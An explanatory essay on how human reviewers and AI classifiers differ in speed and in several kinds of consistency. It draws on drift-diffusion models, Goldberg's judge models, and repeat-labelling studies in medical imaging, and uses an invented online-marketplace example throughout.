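# Speed and consistency in human and AI classification, and how to combine the two

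## The claim about humans and AI, and what speed and consistency mean

Classification means assigning each item in a collection to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks classify payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and researchers classify interview answers by topic. People once did nearly all of this work by hand, and AI systems now do much of it. A common view is that people are slow but consistent while AI is fast but more variable, so a system using both can beat either. That may be true in some settings, but it is hard to test as stated because people use "consistent" for at least five different properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others.

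When an online marketplace labels each new product listing as allowed or prohibited, the correct label is the one that its rules, properly applied, give to that listing. Someone has to establish what that label is, and the method affects what the data can show. *HyPAC* (2026), which presents a way of dividing labelling work between AI models and people, defines the correct label as the human expert's label. This is reasonable if the goal is to save expert time, but it makes the expert 100% accurate by definition, so the data can't show whether people or AI label better. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) uses reference labels that depend partly on AI. A small group of experts could not guarantee a complete set of correct answers about clinical trials, so the project combined human and AI annotations. An AI model adjudicated, and experts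 reviewed the cases where its confidence was low, plus a random sample.

Suppose the marketplace does have trustworthy labels for 1,000 listings, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier flags 120 listings and is right about 80 of them. The 40 permitted listings it flagged are false positives, and the 20 prohibited listings it missed are false negatives. Its accuracy, the share of all listings it labeled correctly, is 94%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when one category is rare.

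Most proposals for combining people and AI are called "human in the loop", a term that covers arrangements with little in common. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) starts with the usual terms. A person *in* the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a person *on* the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, and a system with people *out of* the loop runs without them. The paper then sorts arrangements by how much the person can change the result. Under "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the process but cannot alter its output, like a marketplace supervisor with an off switch. Under "endpoint action", the machine does its work and hands over to a person, whose answer becomes the output. Under "involved interaction", the two can pass work back and forth any number of times.

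*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems by who controls the decision. It keeps "human in the loop" for systems where the AI decides and people correct it, and proposes "AI in the loop" for systems where a person decides with the AI's support. Its examples of the first type include fraud detection with human confirmation and automated grading in which an instructor reviews the uncertain cases. Choosing a patient's treatment plan is an example of the second.

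### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the claim has five premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the other four:

1. People are slow.
2. People are consistent.
3. AI is fast.
4. AI is variable.
5. Therefore a system that combines people and AI does better than either alone.

The conclusion needs a further premise about which items people and AI each get wrong, because speed and consistency do not determine this. If both mislabel the same listings, pooling their labels cannot correct those listings. Practitioners also tend to justify combined systems without mentioning human consistency. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, for instance, contrasts the speed and scale of large language models (LLMs, AI systems that produce text from a written instruction, or prompt) with the expertise and critical judgement of human reviewers.

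An older tradition held that machines were more consistent than people. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full. It has six abilities for people, including perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and five for machines, including responding quickly and doing repetitive, routine work. The reasoning was that machines make fewer mistakes in routine tasks, give more uniform responses and do not get bored. Jordan, a critic of the list, summarized it in 1963 as saying that people are flexible but cannot be depended on to perform consistently, while machines perform consistently but are not flexible.

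Fitts treated the list as provisional. The 1951 report noted that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build, and by 1962 he was calling the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading". Later critics whom de Winter and Dodou discuss went further and denied that people and computers have fixed strengths, because giving part of a job to a computer changes how the person does the rest. That objection also applies to the modern claim, since a reviewer may perform differently with an AI than alone.

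Machines in 1951 followed a fixed procedure, whereas an LLM usually chooses its words partly at random and its answer depends on how the prompt is phrased. It is therefore at least reasonable to suspect that an LLM's labels will vary. The same suspicion doesn't apply to a conventional model that is trained once and then left unchanged, because it will normally return the same label for the same input.

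### Five meanings of consistency

Each meaning below holds some things fixed and varies another.

| Meaning | What varies | The question for the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The occasion | Does the same reviewer, or the same model, give this listing the same label next week? |
| Inter-rater agreement | The classifier | Do two reviewers, or two models, give this listing the same label? |
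| Stability under rewording | The phrasing of the instruction | Does the label survive a rephrased rule that means the same thing? |
| Stability across versions or time | The model release, or the reviewer's habits | Does this year's model label listings as last year's did? |
| Even accuracy | The kind of item | Is the classifier as accurate on antiques as on phone cases? |

The standard way to measure repeatability is to give someone the same items again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that this takes time and money and that raters can be tired or careless, but also that low repeatability harms both accuracy and agreement between raters. For a person, repeatability is hard to separate from stability over time, because someone who relabels a listing after six months has learned and forgotten things. With a model, a researcher can hold the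 version fixed and test the two separately. When one human annotator and the LLM GPT-4o relabelled the same news texts in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), the model repeated its own labels more reliably.

A fair comparison of consistency sets one person's repeatability against one model's, and agreement among people against agreement among models. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) mixes these measures in its summary table, which lists the consistency of LLMs as "high within each LLM" and that of humans as "variable between annotators". Both entries may well be true, but the first describes one model at a time and the second describes differences among several people, so together they give no reason to think that a person is less consistent than a model.

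*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale. It separates agreement between annotators from each annotator's stability on repeated pairs, and from performance on "catch" items whose two responses were identical. When pairs were repeated after a long delay and in reverse order, ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Individual annotators were therefore steady, but they differed from one another more when judging overall similarity and meaning than when judging form.

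Rewording is mainly a concern with LLMs, whose tendency to change labels when the prompt changes is called prompt sensitivity. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier research in which minor changes to a prompt shifted the labels. A closely related test keeps the wording the same but changes the presentation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined LLMs as judges that pick the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was almost perfectly repeatable across runs on one benchmark, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of the items when the two answers swapped places, which measuring repeatability alone would not have revealed.

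Stability across versions matters because a supplier can replace a model overnight while the marketplace's rules stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) followed AI judges across successive releases from the developer MiniMax. It cautions that such a sequence can reveal a shift but not isolate its cause, because it is not a controlled experiment. People's judgments also drift. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts sensitivity to change as part of a human-AI system's reliability, and includes both human learning and model updates among the changes that can disrupt such a system.

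Unlike the other properties, evenness of accuracy can't be measured without knowing the correct labels. It may also matter most for combining people with AI. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that LLM labels get worse on tasks that need subtle distinctions or specialist knowledge, and can get worse on non-English text. People's accuracy is probably uneven too. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, disagreement among human annotators rose with the length of the lyric line up to 10–12 words and then fell, though disagreement is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

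So "AI is variable" could be false of a model's repeatability but true of its accuracy across kinds of item. If a model's labels for the same item change between runs, taking the majority label from several runs may help. But more runs will mostly repeat the mistakes of a model that is consistently bad at antiques, and the marketplace would do better to find someone who knows antiques.

### Repeatable and wrong

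The marketplace might use a filter that prohibits every listing containing the word "replica" and allows everything else. In a hypothetical test on ten listings, five break the rules. The filter catches the two that contain the word and misses the other three. It also wrongly prohibits one of the five permitted listings, a replica dinosaur skull. It labels six of the ten listings correctly, so its accuracy is 60%. If it is run again on the same listings, it produces the same ten labels, so its repeatability is 100%.

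Repeatability sets an upper limit on accuracy. If a reviewer gives a listing two different labels on two occasions, at most one of them is correct. A reviewer who changes the label on a share $d$ of the listings therefore has an average accuracy over the two passes of at most $1 - d/2$, so changing 10% of the labels limits it to 95%. The same limit applies to the average accuracy of two reviewers who disagree on a share $d$ of the listings. Repeatability sets no lower limit, because a classifier that always gives the same listing the same label can have any accuracy, including zero.

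Real models show the gap too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question a student ran. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in about three quarters of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was, if anything, slightly more accurate.

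These questions are hard and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the 48% should not be used as an estimate for current systems or for simple labelling. Self-agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition that Ding examined, but it was a weak signal, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On these questions, the signal was weakest for the model that agreed with itself most. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges, which can give highly stable scores and still show limited agreement with human raters.

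### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters classifiers when one label is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each prohibit a random 10% of listings without reading them, they will still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both keep saying "allowed". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

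Suppose two reviewers label 100 listings. Both prohibit 5, both allow 85, and each prohibits another 5 that the other allows. They agree on 90 listings, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each reviewer prohibits 10% and allows 90%, so $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44.

Now suppose that both reviewers prohibit the same 45 and allow the same 45, and again disagree on ten. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is only 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.80 only because the mix of labels has changed. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, lists label imbalance among the factors that affect reliability estimates and recommends that researchers also report confidence intervals and examine the pattern of disagreements. Many studies use Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa. It is a related score that can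 handle several raters and missing labels.

Kappa compares two sets of labels. These could be one reviewer's labels from Monday and from Friday, two reviewers' labels, or a model's labels and the correct ones. The formula is the same in each case, so a kappa of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which labels the researchers compared.

### Two kinds of speed

Latency is the time it takes to finish one item, and throughput is the number of items finished per hour. A reviewer who handles 30 listings an hour, one after another, spends two minutes on each. Employing 34 such reviewers raises throughput to 1,020 listings an hour and can shorten the wait before a review, but each review still takes two minutes.

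AI speed also consists of latency and throughput, and a model can have a modest advantage in one and a large advantage in the other. *HyPAC* distinguishes "non-thinking" models, which answer without extended reasoning and are cheaper and less accurate, from "thinking" models, which reason at length first. If a thinking model needs a minute per listing and 20 copies run side by side, the latency is half the reviewer's, but the throughput is 1,200 listings an hour, as much as 40 reviewers. Much of what people mean by "AI is fast" is that copying a model is easier than hiring and training a person.

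### The worked case

It helps to compare every way of combining human and AI labels using the same numbers. The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real marketplace, reviewer or model.

The marketplace receives 1,000 listings an hour, and each has two possible labels, one of which is correct. The AI can label all of them, while one person can label 30 an hour. Eighty percent of the listings are easy and 20% are hard.

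| | Easy listings | Hard listings | All listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per hour | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| AI labels correctly | 92% (736) | 57% (114) | 85% (850) |
| A person labels correctly | 82.5% (660) | 70% (140) | 80% (800) |

The bottom row shows what people would get right if there were enough of them to label everything. A single reviewer labels 3% of the hourly load.

Within each group, errors are independent. On hard listings, for example, the person is wrong 30% of the time whether or not the AI got that listing right. This assumption is generous to combining the two, since a listing that misleads a model may well mislead a reviewer for the same reason. The numbers also favour combination, because the AI is better overall but the person is better on the hard fifth of listings.

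In this case, "AI is variable" means that the AI's accuracy is uneven. It is 35 percentage points lower on hard listings than on easy ones, while the person's is 12.5 points lower. The case does not cover how often either would give the same listing the same label again. False positives and false negatives count as equally bad, and the reviewer's pace and accuracy stay the same throughout a shift. Listings do not arrive marked as easy or hard, so any system that treats the two differently needs a way to tell them apart.

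## Why people classify slowly and how consistent they are

In the worked case, a reviewer spends two minutes on each listing. Much of that time goes to reading the description and looking at the photographs, but some goes to deciding, and reviewers have some control over how long that takes. Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978. In the model, a person choosing between two options collects noisy evidence and answers once enough of it favors one option.

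Imagine a running total that starts at zero. Each moment adds a little evidence, which on average favours the correct label but is partly random. If the total reaches $a$, the reviewer gives the correct label, and if it reaches $-a$ first, the reviewer gives the wrong one. The boundary $a$ is therefore the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before answering. The drift $v$ is the average rate at which evidence for the correct label builds up, so it is higher for an easy listing or a skilled reviewer. If the random part has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

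$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $v = 1$ and time in arbitrary units, this gives:

| Boundary $a$ | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Same label on two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 61% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 1.36 | 91% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer gathers fresh evidence each time, so the two labels match when both are right or both are wrong.

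Raising the boundary from 1 to 1.5 increases accuracy from 88.1% to 95.3% and makes the average decision 78% longer. Raising it to 2 adds only another 2.9 percentage points and makes the average decision 42% longer than at 1.5. In this model, the higher boundary that slows reviewers down also makes them more consistent, so a manager who tells reviewers to hurry should expect them to contradict themselves more often.

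Reviewers are less accurate, slower and less consistent on hard listings. If the drift falls to 0.5 and the boundary stays at 1.5, accuracy drops to 82%, the decision takes 40% longer, and the reviewer repeats the label only 70% of the time. If a listing is misleading, so that the evidence points to the wrong label, gathering more evidence before deciding makes the reviewer less accurate. With a drift of −1 and a boundary of 1.5, the reviewer is right less than 5% of the time but still gives the same label twice in 91% of cases.

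Psychologists developed the model for decisions that take a second or two. A two-minute review includes rereading and looking things up, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how a real reviewer would perform.

### Bias and noise

The drift-diffusion calculation covers only one kind of inconsistency, that of one person on different occasions. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give a fuller breakdown in their book *Noise* (2021). They call the average error of a group of judges bias, and the scatter of their judgements noise. Noise has three parts:

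- **Level noise** is the difference in overall severity between judges. One reviewer prohibits more listings than another across the board.
- **Stable pattern noise** comes from individual reactions to particular kinds of case. Two reviewers may prohibit the same number of listings, but one is hard on supplements and the other on replicas.
- **Occasion noise** is the difference between a person's judgements of the same case at different times.

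When judges give numerical scores, the parts add up as squares:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2$$

Suppose reviewers score how risky each listing is, and their scores are 6 points too high on average, with level noise of 6 points, pattern noise of 8 and occasion noise of 4. (These numbers are invented.) The mean squared error is then 36 + 36 + 64 + 16 = 152. Occasion noise accounts for only 16 of that, so perfectly repeatable reviewers would still have 89% of the error. Errors in right-or-wrong labels do not split up this neatly, but a repeatability study of such labels still measures only occasion noise.

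### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Occasion noise can still noticeably reduce accuracy. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) estimated by how much. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each judged 861 psychiatric patients, about half of them psychotic and the rest neurotic, from the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

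Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the actual diagnosis, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on. The margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, but it held up on new cases. When he built each formula from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

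A formula fitted to a person's past decisions can be more accurate than the person because it leaves out some of their errors. Suppose a marketplace reviewer relies mainly on a suspiciously low price and a newly opened seller account, but gives the price too much weight on some days and too little on others. Over hundreds of decisions these swings mostly cancel out, so a formula fitted to those decisions applies the reviewer's average weight to every listing. The swings had nothing to do with whether a listing broke the rules, so removing them can only help. The formula still repeats errors that come from a mistaken belief the reviewer holds every day.

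The formula also loses something, since a psychologist may notice combinations of scores that a linear formula can't express. Goldberg set the two effects against each other:

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $r_m$ and $r_a$ are the correlations of the psychologist's formula and the psychologist's own ratings with the diagnosis. $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and $G$ is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that one. $R_s$ is how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and $C$ is how well the psychologist spots patterns that linear formulas miss. Goldberg's averages were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. Compared with the psychologist, the formula therefore gains about 0.072 by applying the weights consistently and loses about 0.046 by missing the subtler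 patterns. The net gain of about 0.026 is close to the average advantage of 0.028 that Goldberg found.

This evidence of inconsistency is indirect, because the comparison does not use repeat ratings of the same profiles, and an $R_s$ below 1 reflects subtle but systematic judgement as well as random variation. Goldberg's results for the whole group do support his explanation, though. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

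Robyn Dawes took the argument further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which presents evidence that even formulas with crude weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. The weights could be chosen by intuition, fitted to imitate a judge, or all equal. Using the same weights every time seems to matter more than using ideal ones. However, both works concern cues that somebody has already turned into numbers. A marketplace listing arrives as text and photographs, and turning those into cues is a large part of the reviewer's job.

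### Specialists who labelled the same images twice

Researchers tested repeatability directly in four studies of medical images:

- Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, had five experts label deposits of the protein amyloid in images of brain tissue. Each image could show cored plaques, diffuse plaques, deposits in blood vessels, or any mixture of them.
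- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of Machine and Human Examiners for Detection of Laryngeal Penetration*, had three physicians judge from X-ray videos whether swallowed material had entered the patient's airway.
- Labronici, Belangero and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Characteristics of Proximal Ulna Fractures*, had three surgeons sort fractures near the elbow into seven types, using a new scheme.
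- Seki, Kashima and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of Mandibular Cortical Index Classification Among Dental Examiners*, had eight dentists grade the edge of the lower jawbone on X-rays from smooth (1) to porous (3), which can help screen for osteoporosis.

| Study | Items labelled again | Interval | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 600 images chosen for each expert, plus 745 shared | Six months | Average raw agreement 93% (cored), 92% (diffuse), 98% (blood vessels) |
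| Kim and colleagues | 173 videos | Four weeks | Kappa 0.93, 0.83 and 0.69 |
| Labronici and colleagues | 39 fractures | 30 days | Raw agreement 87%, 82% and 82% |
| Seki and colleagues | 100 X-rays | At least two weeks | Weighted kappa from 0.26 to 0.76 |

Two of the rows give raw agreement and the other two correct for chance, so the rows aren't a ranking. The results for the radiologist on the dental panel give some idea of how the scales compare. He gave 81 of the 100 X-rays the same grade both times, and his weighted kappa, which treats a one-grade change as less serious than a two-grade change, was 0.70.

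The amyloid result is the most impressive because the two rounds were six months apart, but it slightly overstates how consistent the experts were over that time. They saw each repeated image three times in the second round, so three of the four labels used for each agreement score came from that round. An expert whose standards had shifted over the six months could still have labeled an image the same way all three times.

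The same experts often disagreed with each other. The average kappa between pairs of them was 0.50 for cored plaques, 0.46 for diffuse plaques and 0.76 for deposits in blood vessels. Among images in which at least one expert saw a cored plaque, all five saw one in only 11%, and just one expert did in 44%. One expert differed most from the others on both diffuse plaques and blood vessel deposits, but a different expert differed most on cored plaques. This looks much more like stable pattern noise than occasion noise, with each expert applying a consistent but personal idea of what a cored plaque looks like.

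Two undergraduates with no formal training in neuropathology also took part, and their repeatability was 92%, 90% and 97%, barely below the experts'. So people can learn to apply a category consistently without much expertise, and consistent labels are poor evidence of expertise.

Wong and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the labels, and their results agree with Goldberg's finding about averaging. They trained one model on consensus labels, which counted an image as positive if at least two experts had labelled it positive, and trained each of the others on a single expert's labels. On average, the consensus model predicted an individual expert's labels better than the model trained on that expert's labels did, except for cored plaques in the second round. Pooling apparently removed quirks in each expert's labelling that did not help to predict even that expert's labels.

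The swallowing and fracture studies both made the task easier than it might be in practice. Kim and colleagues tried to choose videos in which the answer was evident, which probably raised repeatability. Even so, the physician with one year of experience had a kappa of only 0.69. This physician repeated 98% of the "abnormal" judgements from the first session but only 68% of the "normal" ones, so most of the changes were from "normal" to "abnormal", which a single kappa doesn't show.

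The surgeons had written and illustrated definitions and no time limit. Their experience ranged from 9 to 30 years, with no clear effect on repeatability. All three chose the same type in 77% of cases, not far below the rate at which each surgeon repeated their own choice. Good definitions may narrow the differences between people, but the study had no comparison group without them. With only 39 fractures, the estimates are rough, and an observed 82% is compatible with a true figure from about 67% to 91%.

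### Eight dentists and a chatbot

The dental study has the widest range of human results and the most direct comparison with generative AI. The six qualified dentists with at least two years of experience had weighted kappas between 0.62 and 0.76, while the two postgraduate residents had 0.42 and 0.26. Seki and colleagues gave the same file of X-rays to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents, twice, at least two weeks apart. It gave 99 of the 100 X-rays the same grade both times, for a kappa of 0.99, higher than any dentist's.

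NotebookLM was also faster than the dentists. It graded all 100 images in 1.5 minutes, which is under a second per image. Averaged over the two sessions, the dentists took between 5.5 and 20.5 minutes, or roughly 3 to 12 seconds per image. NotebookLM's time excludes uploading the file, typing the prompt and copying down the results, so the real difference in working time might be modest for a task like this one.

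The slower dentists were not more consistent than the faster ones. The radiologist was the fastest of the eight and the second most consistent, while one of the two residents took 15 minutes and had the second-lowest kappa. The drift-diffusion model can accommodate this. Taking longer should make a given person more consistent, but a skilled reader gathers evidence faster and so can be both quick and consistent.

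The panel also shows level noise and occasion noise. In the first session, the share of X-rays that a dentist graded as smooth ranged from 15% to 58%. The resident at 15% went up to 45% in the second session, which explains much of her low repeatability. But her agreement with the radiologist also rose, from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.68. She may have been learning, or remembering earlier images, since the order was the same in both sessions. Any changed answer lowers repeatability, even if the new answer is better.

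NotebookLM was consistent, but its agreement with the dentists was close to chance. Its kappa with each of them was between −0.07 and 0.16 across the two sessions, and it confused the smooth and porous grades in 10% to 18% of cases, depending on the dentist and the session. It graded one X-ray as porous both times when the radiologist and most of the dentists called it smooth. Seki and colleagues had no bone-density measurements to settle who was right, so the study doesn't directly measure accuracy. They also ran the tool only once per session and never reworded the prompt, so the 0.99 doesn't reflect how sensitive the grades are to the prompt's wording.

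The swallowing study shows that a repeatable model can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its model, a purpose-built image classifier, had a repeatability of 1.00, as expected of a fixed program. The model's kappas with the three physicians ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, and the physicians' kappas with each other ranged from 0.46 to 0.78.

### Differences in ability

All of these studies used small groups, most of them specialists. Many organisations rely on a wider pool of reviewers, whose ability can vary a great deal. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, examined this variation in face recognition, where software often proposes a match and a person checks it. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard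 test of face-recognition ability and compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People with high scores were much more likely to agree with the systems' judgements. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

The study measured agreement with algorithms, not accuracy or whether people repeat their own judgements. Dunn, White and colleagues measured ability more directly in *Too good to be true*. They asked people to tell AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones. The 36 "super-recognizers", people with exceptional face-recognition ability, did 15% better than a typical sample. They also beat motivated, higher-performing controls by 7%, so effort probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

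Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that a person's ability at the task needs measuring just as an AI model's does. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, similarly concludes from the research that both the machine and the human decision-maker need to be evaluated for reliability. The worked case shows why the reviewers' average isn't enough. If half the reviewers labelled 85% of hard listings correctly and the other half 55%, the average would still be 70%, but the weaker half would fall below the AI's 57% on the listings where people are supposed to help.

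### Long sessions and rare targets

Researchers often blame human inconsistency on tiredness. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue and illness among its causes, and Kim and colleagues say that repeatedly viewing swallowing videos makes errors from fatigue hard to avoid. Neither study tested this, and none of the four repeat-labelling studies varied session length.

In classic controlled experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for up to two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. Later psychologists found similar declines in many monitoring tasks and named the effect the vigilance decrement. The size of the effect may differ for reviewers labelling listings, because a listing stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, while a jump is brief. Still, the worked case is probably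 optimistic in assuming that reviewers keep the same pace and accuracy through a whole shift.

Rare targets cause a separate problem that can affect even a fully alert reviewer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, one possible reason is that a reviewer who knows most listings are fine starts with the running total already closer to "allowed".

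Take a boundary of 1, a drift of 1 and a starting point halfway to the "allowed" boundary. If 10% of listings break the rules, as in the earlier example, the calculation gives:

| | Starts neutral | Starts halfway to "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited listings caught | 88% | 64% |
| Permitted listings labelled correctly | 88% | 97% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.47 |

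The leaning reviewer is faster and more accurate overall, but misses three times as many prohibited listings. This is a sensible way to work if both kinds of error matter equally, but not if missing a prohibited listing is much worse than wrongly blocking an allowed one. This reviewer would also be less accurate on a test set with equal numbers of prohibited and allowed listings, so a study that balances its categories can misjudge how people will perform on the real mix.

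### The senses in which people are consistent

A person is most likely to classify consistently if they are trained and use familiar categories over a few weeks or months. Amyloid experts repeated their own earlier answers more than 90% of the time, and the two more experienced physicians in the swallowing study came close to that level of consistency on clear-cut videos. Inexperienced people using a difficult visual scale can be much less consistent, as the dental residents were.

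People usually agree less with each other than with their own earlier decisions, and it's agreement with each other that matters when many reviewers share the work. Even if each of the marketplace's reviewers was very consistent, a seller's chance of approval could depend on which reviewer opened the listing.

In the two studies that tested a machine alongside people, the machine repeated its own labels more reliably than any person did. This runs against the common claim that people are more consistent, though it covers only two systems, each running on unchanged inputs. If people do have an advantage in consistency, it would have to be of another kind, such as coping with a reworded instruction or staying equally accurate across different kinds of item. The four repeat-labelling studies can't show whether people are better at the latter, because none of them had an independent record of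 the correct labels.

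## Why AI classifies quickly and where its labels vary

NotebookLM could grade a dental X-ray in under a second because most of the work of building a classifier happens during training, before it labels any new items. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its answers fit a large collection of examples. To label a new item, the model only has to convert it into numbers and run them through a fixed series of multiplications and additions that produces a score for each possible label.

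In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer takes longer over a hard listing. A network that answers directly does the same amount of arithmetic for easy and hard listings of the same length. It can also work on many listings at once.

The scale that AI's speed allows is useful even when the results aren't urgent. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to sort descriptions of 13,275 AI applications into a hierarchy of about 40,000 work activities. At the marketplace reviewer's pace of 30 items an hour, one person would need about 11 working weeks to do the same work, even if choosing among thousands of categories took no longer than choosing between two.

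### What step-by-step reasoning costs

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a fairly small model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 trillion operations to read a 500-token listing. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a fiftieth of a second.

A model writes more slowly than it reads because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model must produce them one at a time. The chip must also fetch all the model's weights from memory for each new token. If the weights take up 16 billion bytes and the memory delivers 3.2 trillion bytes a second, each token takes 5 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a one-word label, but writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first adds 5 seconds, making the whole job take about 200 times as long.

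Servers recover much of the lost throughput by batching, which means processing several requests together. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every listing in the batch. In the ideal case, reasoning about a batch of 32 listings would take roughly 6 seconds, the same as for one listing, so the chip would finish about 19,000 an hour.

These are round numbers for an imaginary setup, and reasoning can run much longer. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) had six LLMs sort reports of software problems into three categories. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the models' explanations, and allowed it up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning. At 5 milliseconds a token, using the full allowance would take almost three minutes, longer than the marketplace reviewer spends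 on a listing.

Paying for a bigger model doesn't guarantee better labels either. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine kinds of linguistic labelling, using about 10,000 tokens per label on average. In one task, sorting spoken uses of the word "like" by their function, Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both.

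AI can also be faster at longer jobs. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Zora Wang and colleagues compared people's work on jobs such as data analysis and design with that of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. The agents finished much sooner but did lower-quality work. Those jobs involve planning, writing and using software, so the comparison is a poor guide to how long it takes to label one item.

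### Random sampling and temperature

An LLM's scores do not settle which label it gives. The software first converts the scores into probabilities and then usually draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how much the draw favours the leading option:

$$P(\text{label}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{label}}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_{\text{label}}$ is the score of one label, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives a listing an 80% chance of "prohibited" and a 20% chance of "allowed". Changing the temperature has this effect:

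| Temperature | Chance of "prohibited" | Same label on two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 56% |

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable option. This removes the randomness but gives the model no new information. If the listing is allowed, the model gets it wrong four times in five at a temperature of 1 and every time at 0.

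In the example, no label is much more probable than the others. When one is, random sampling rarely changes the result, and this seems to be the case for most items in many tasks. Gupta and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2. On average, the kappa across runs was 0.88, and all three runs gave the same label for 89.5% of the reports.

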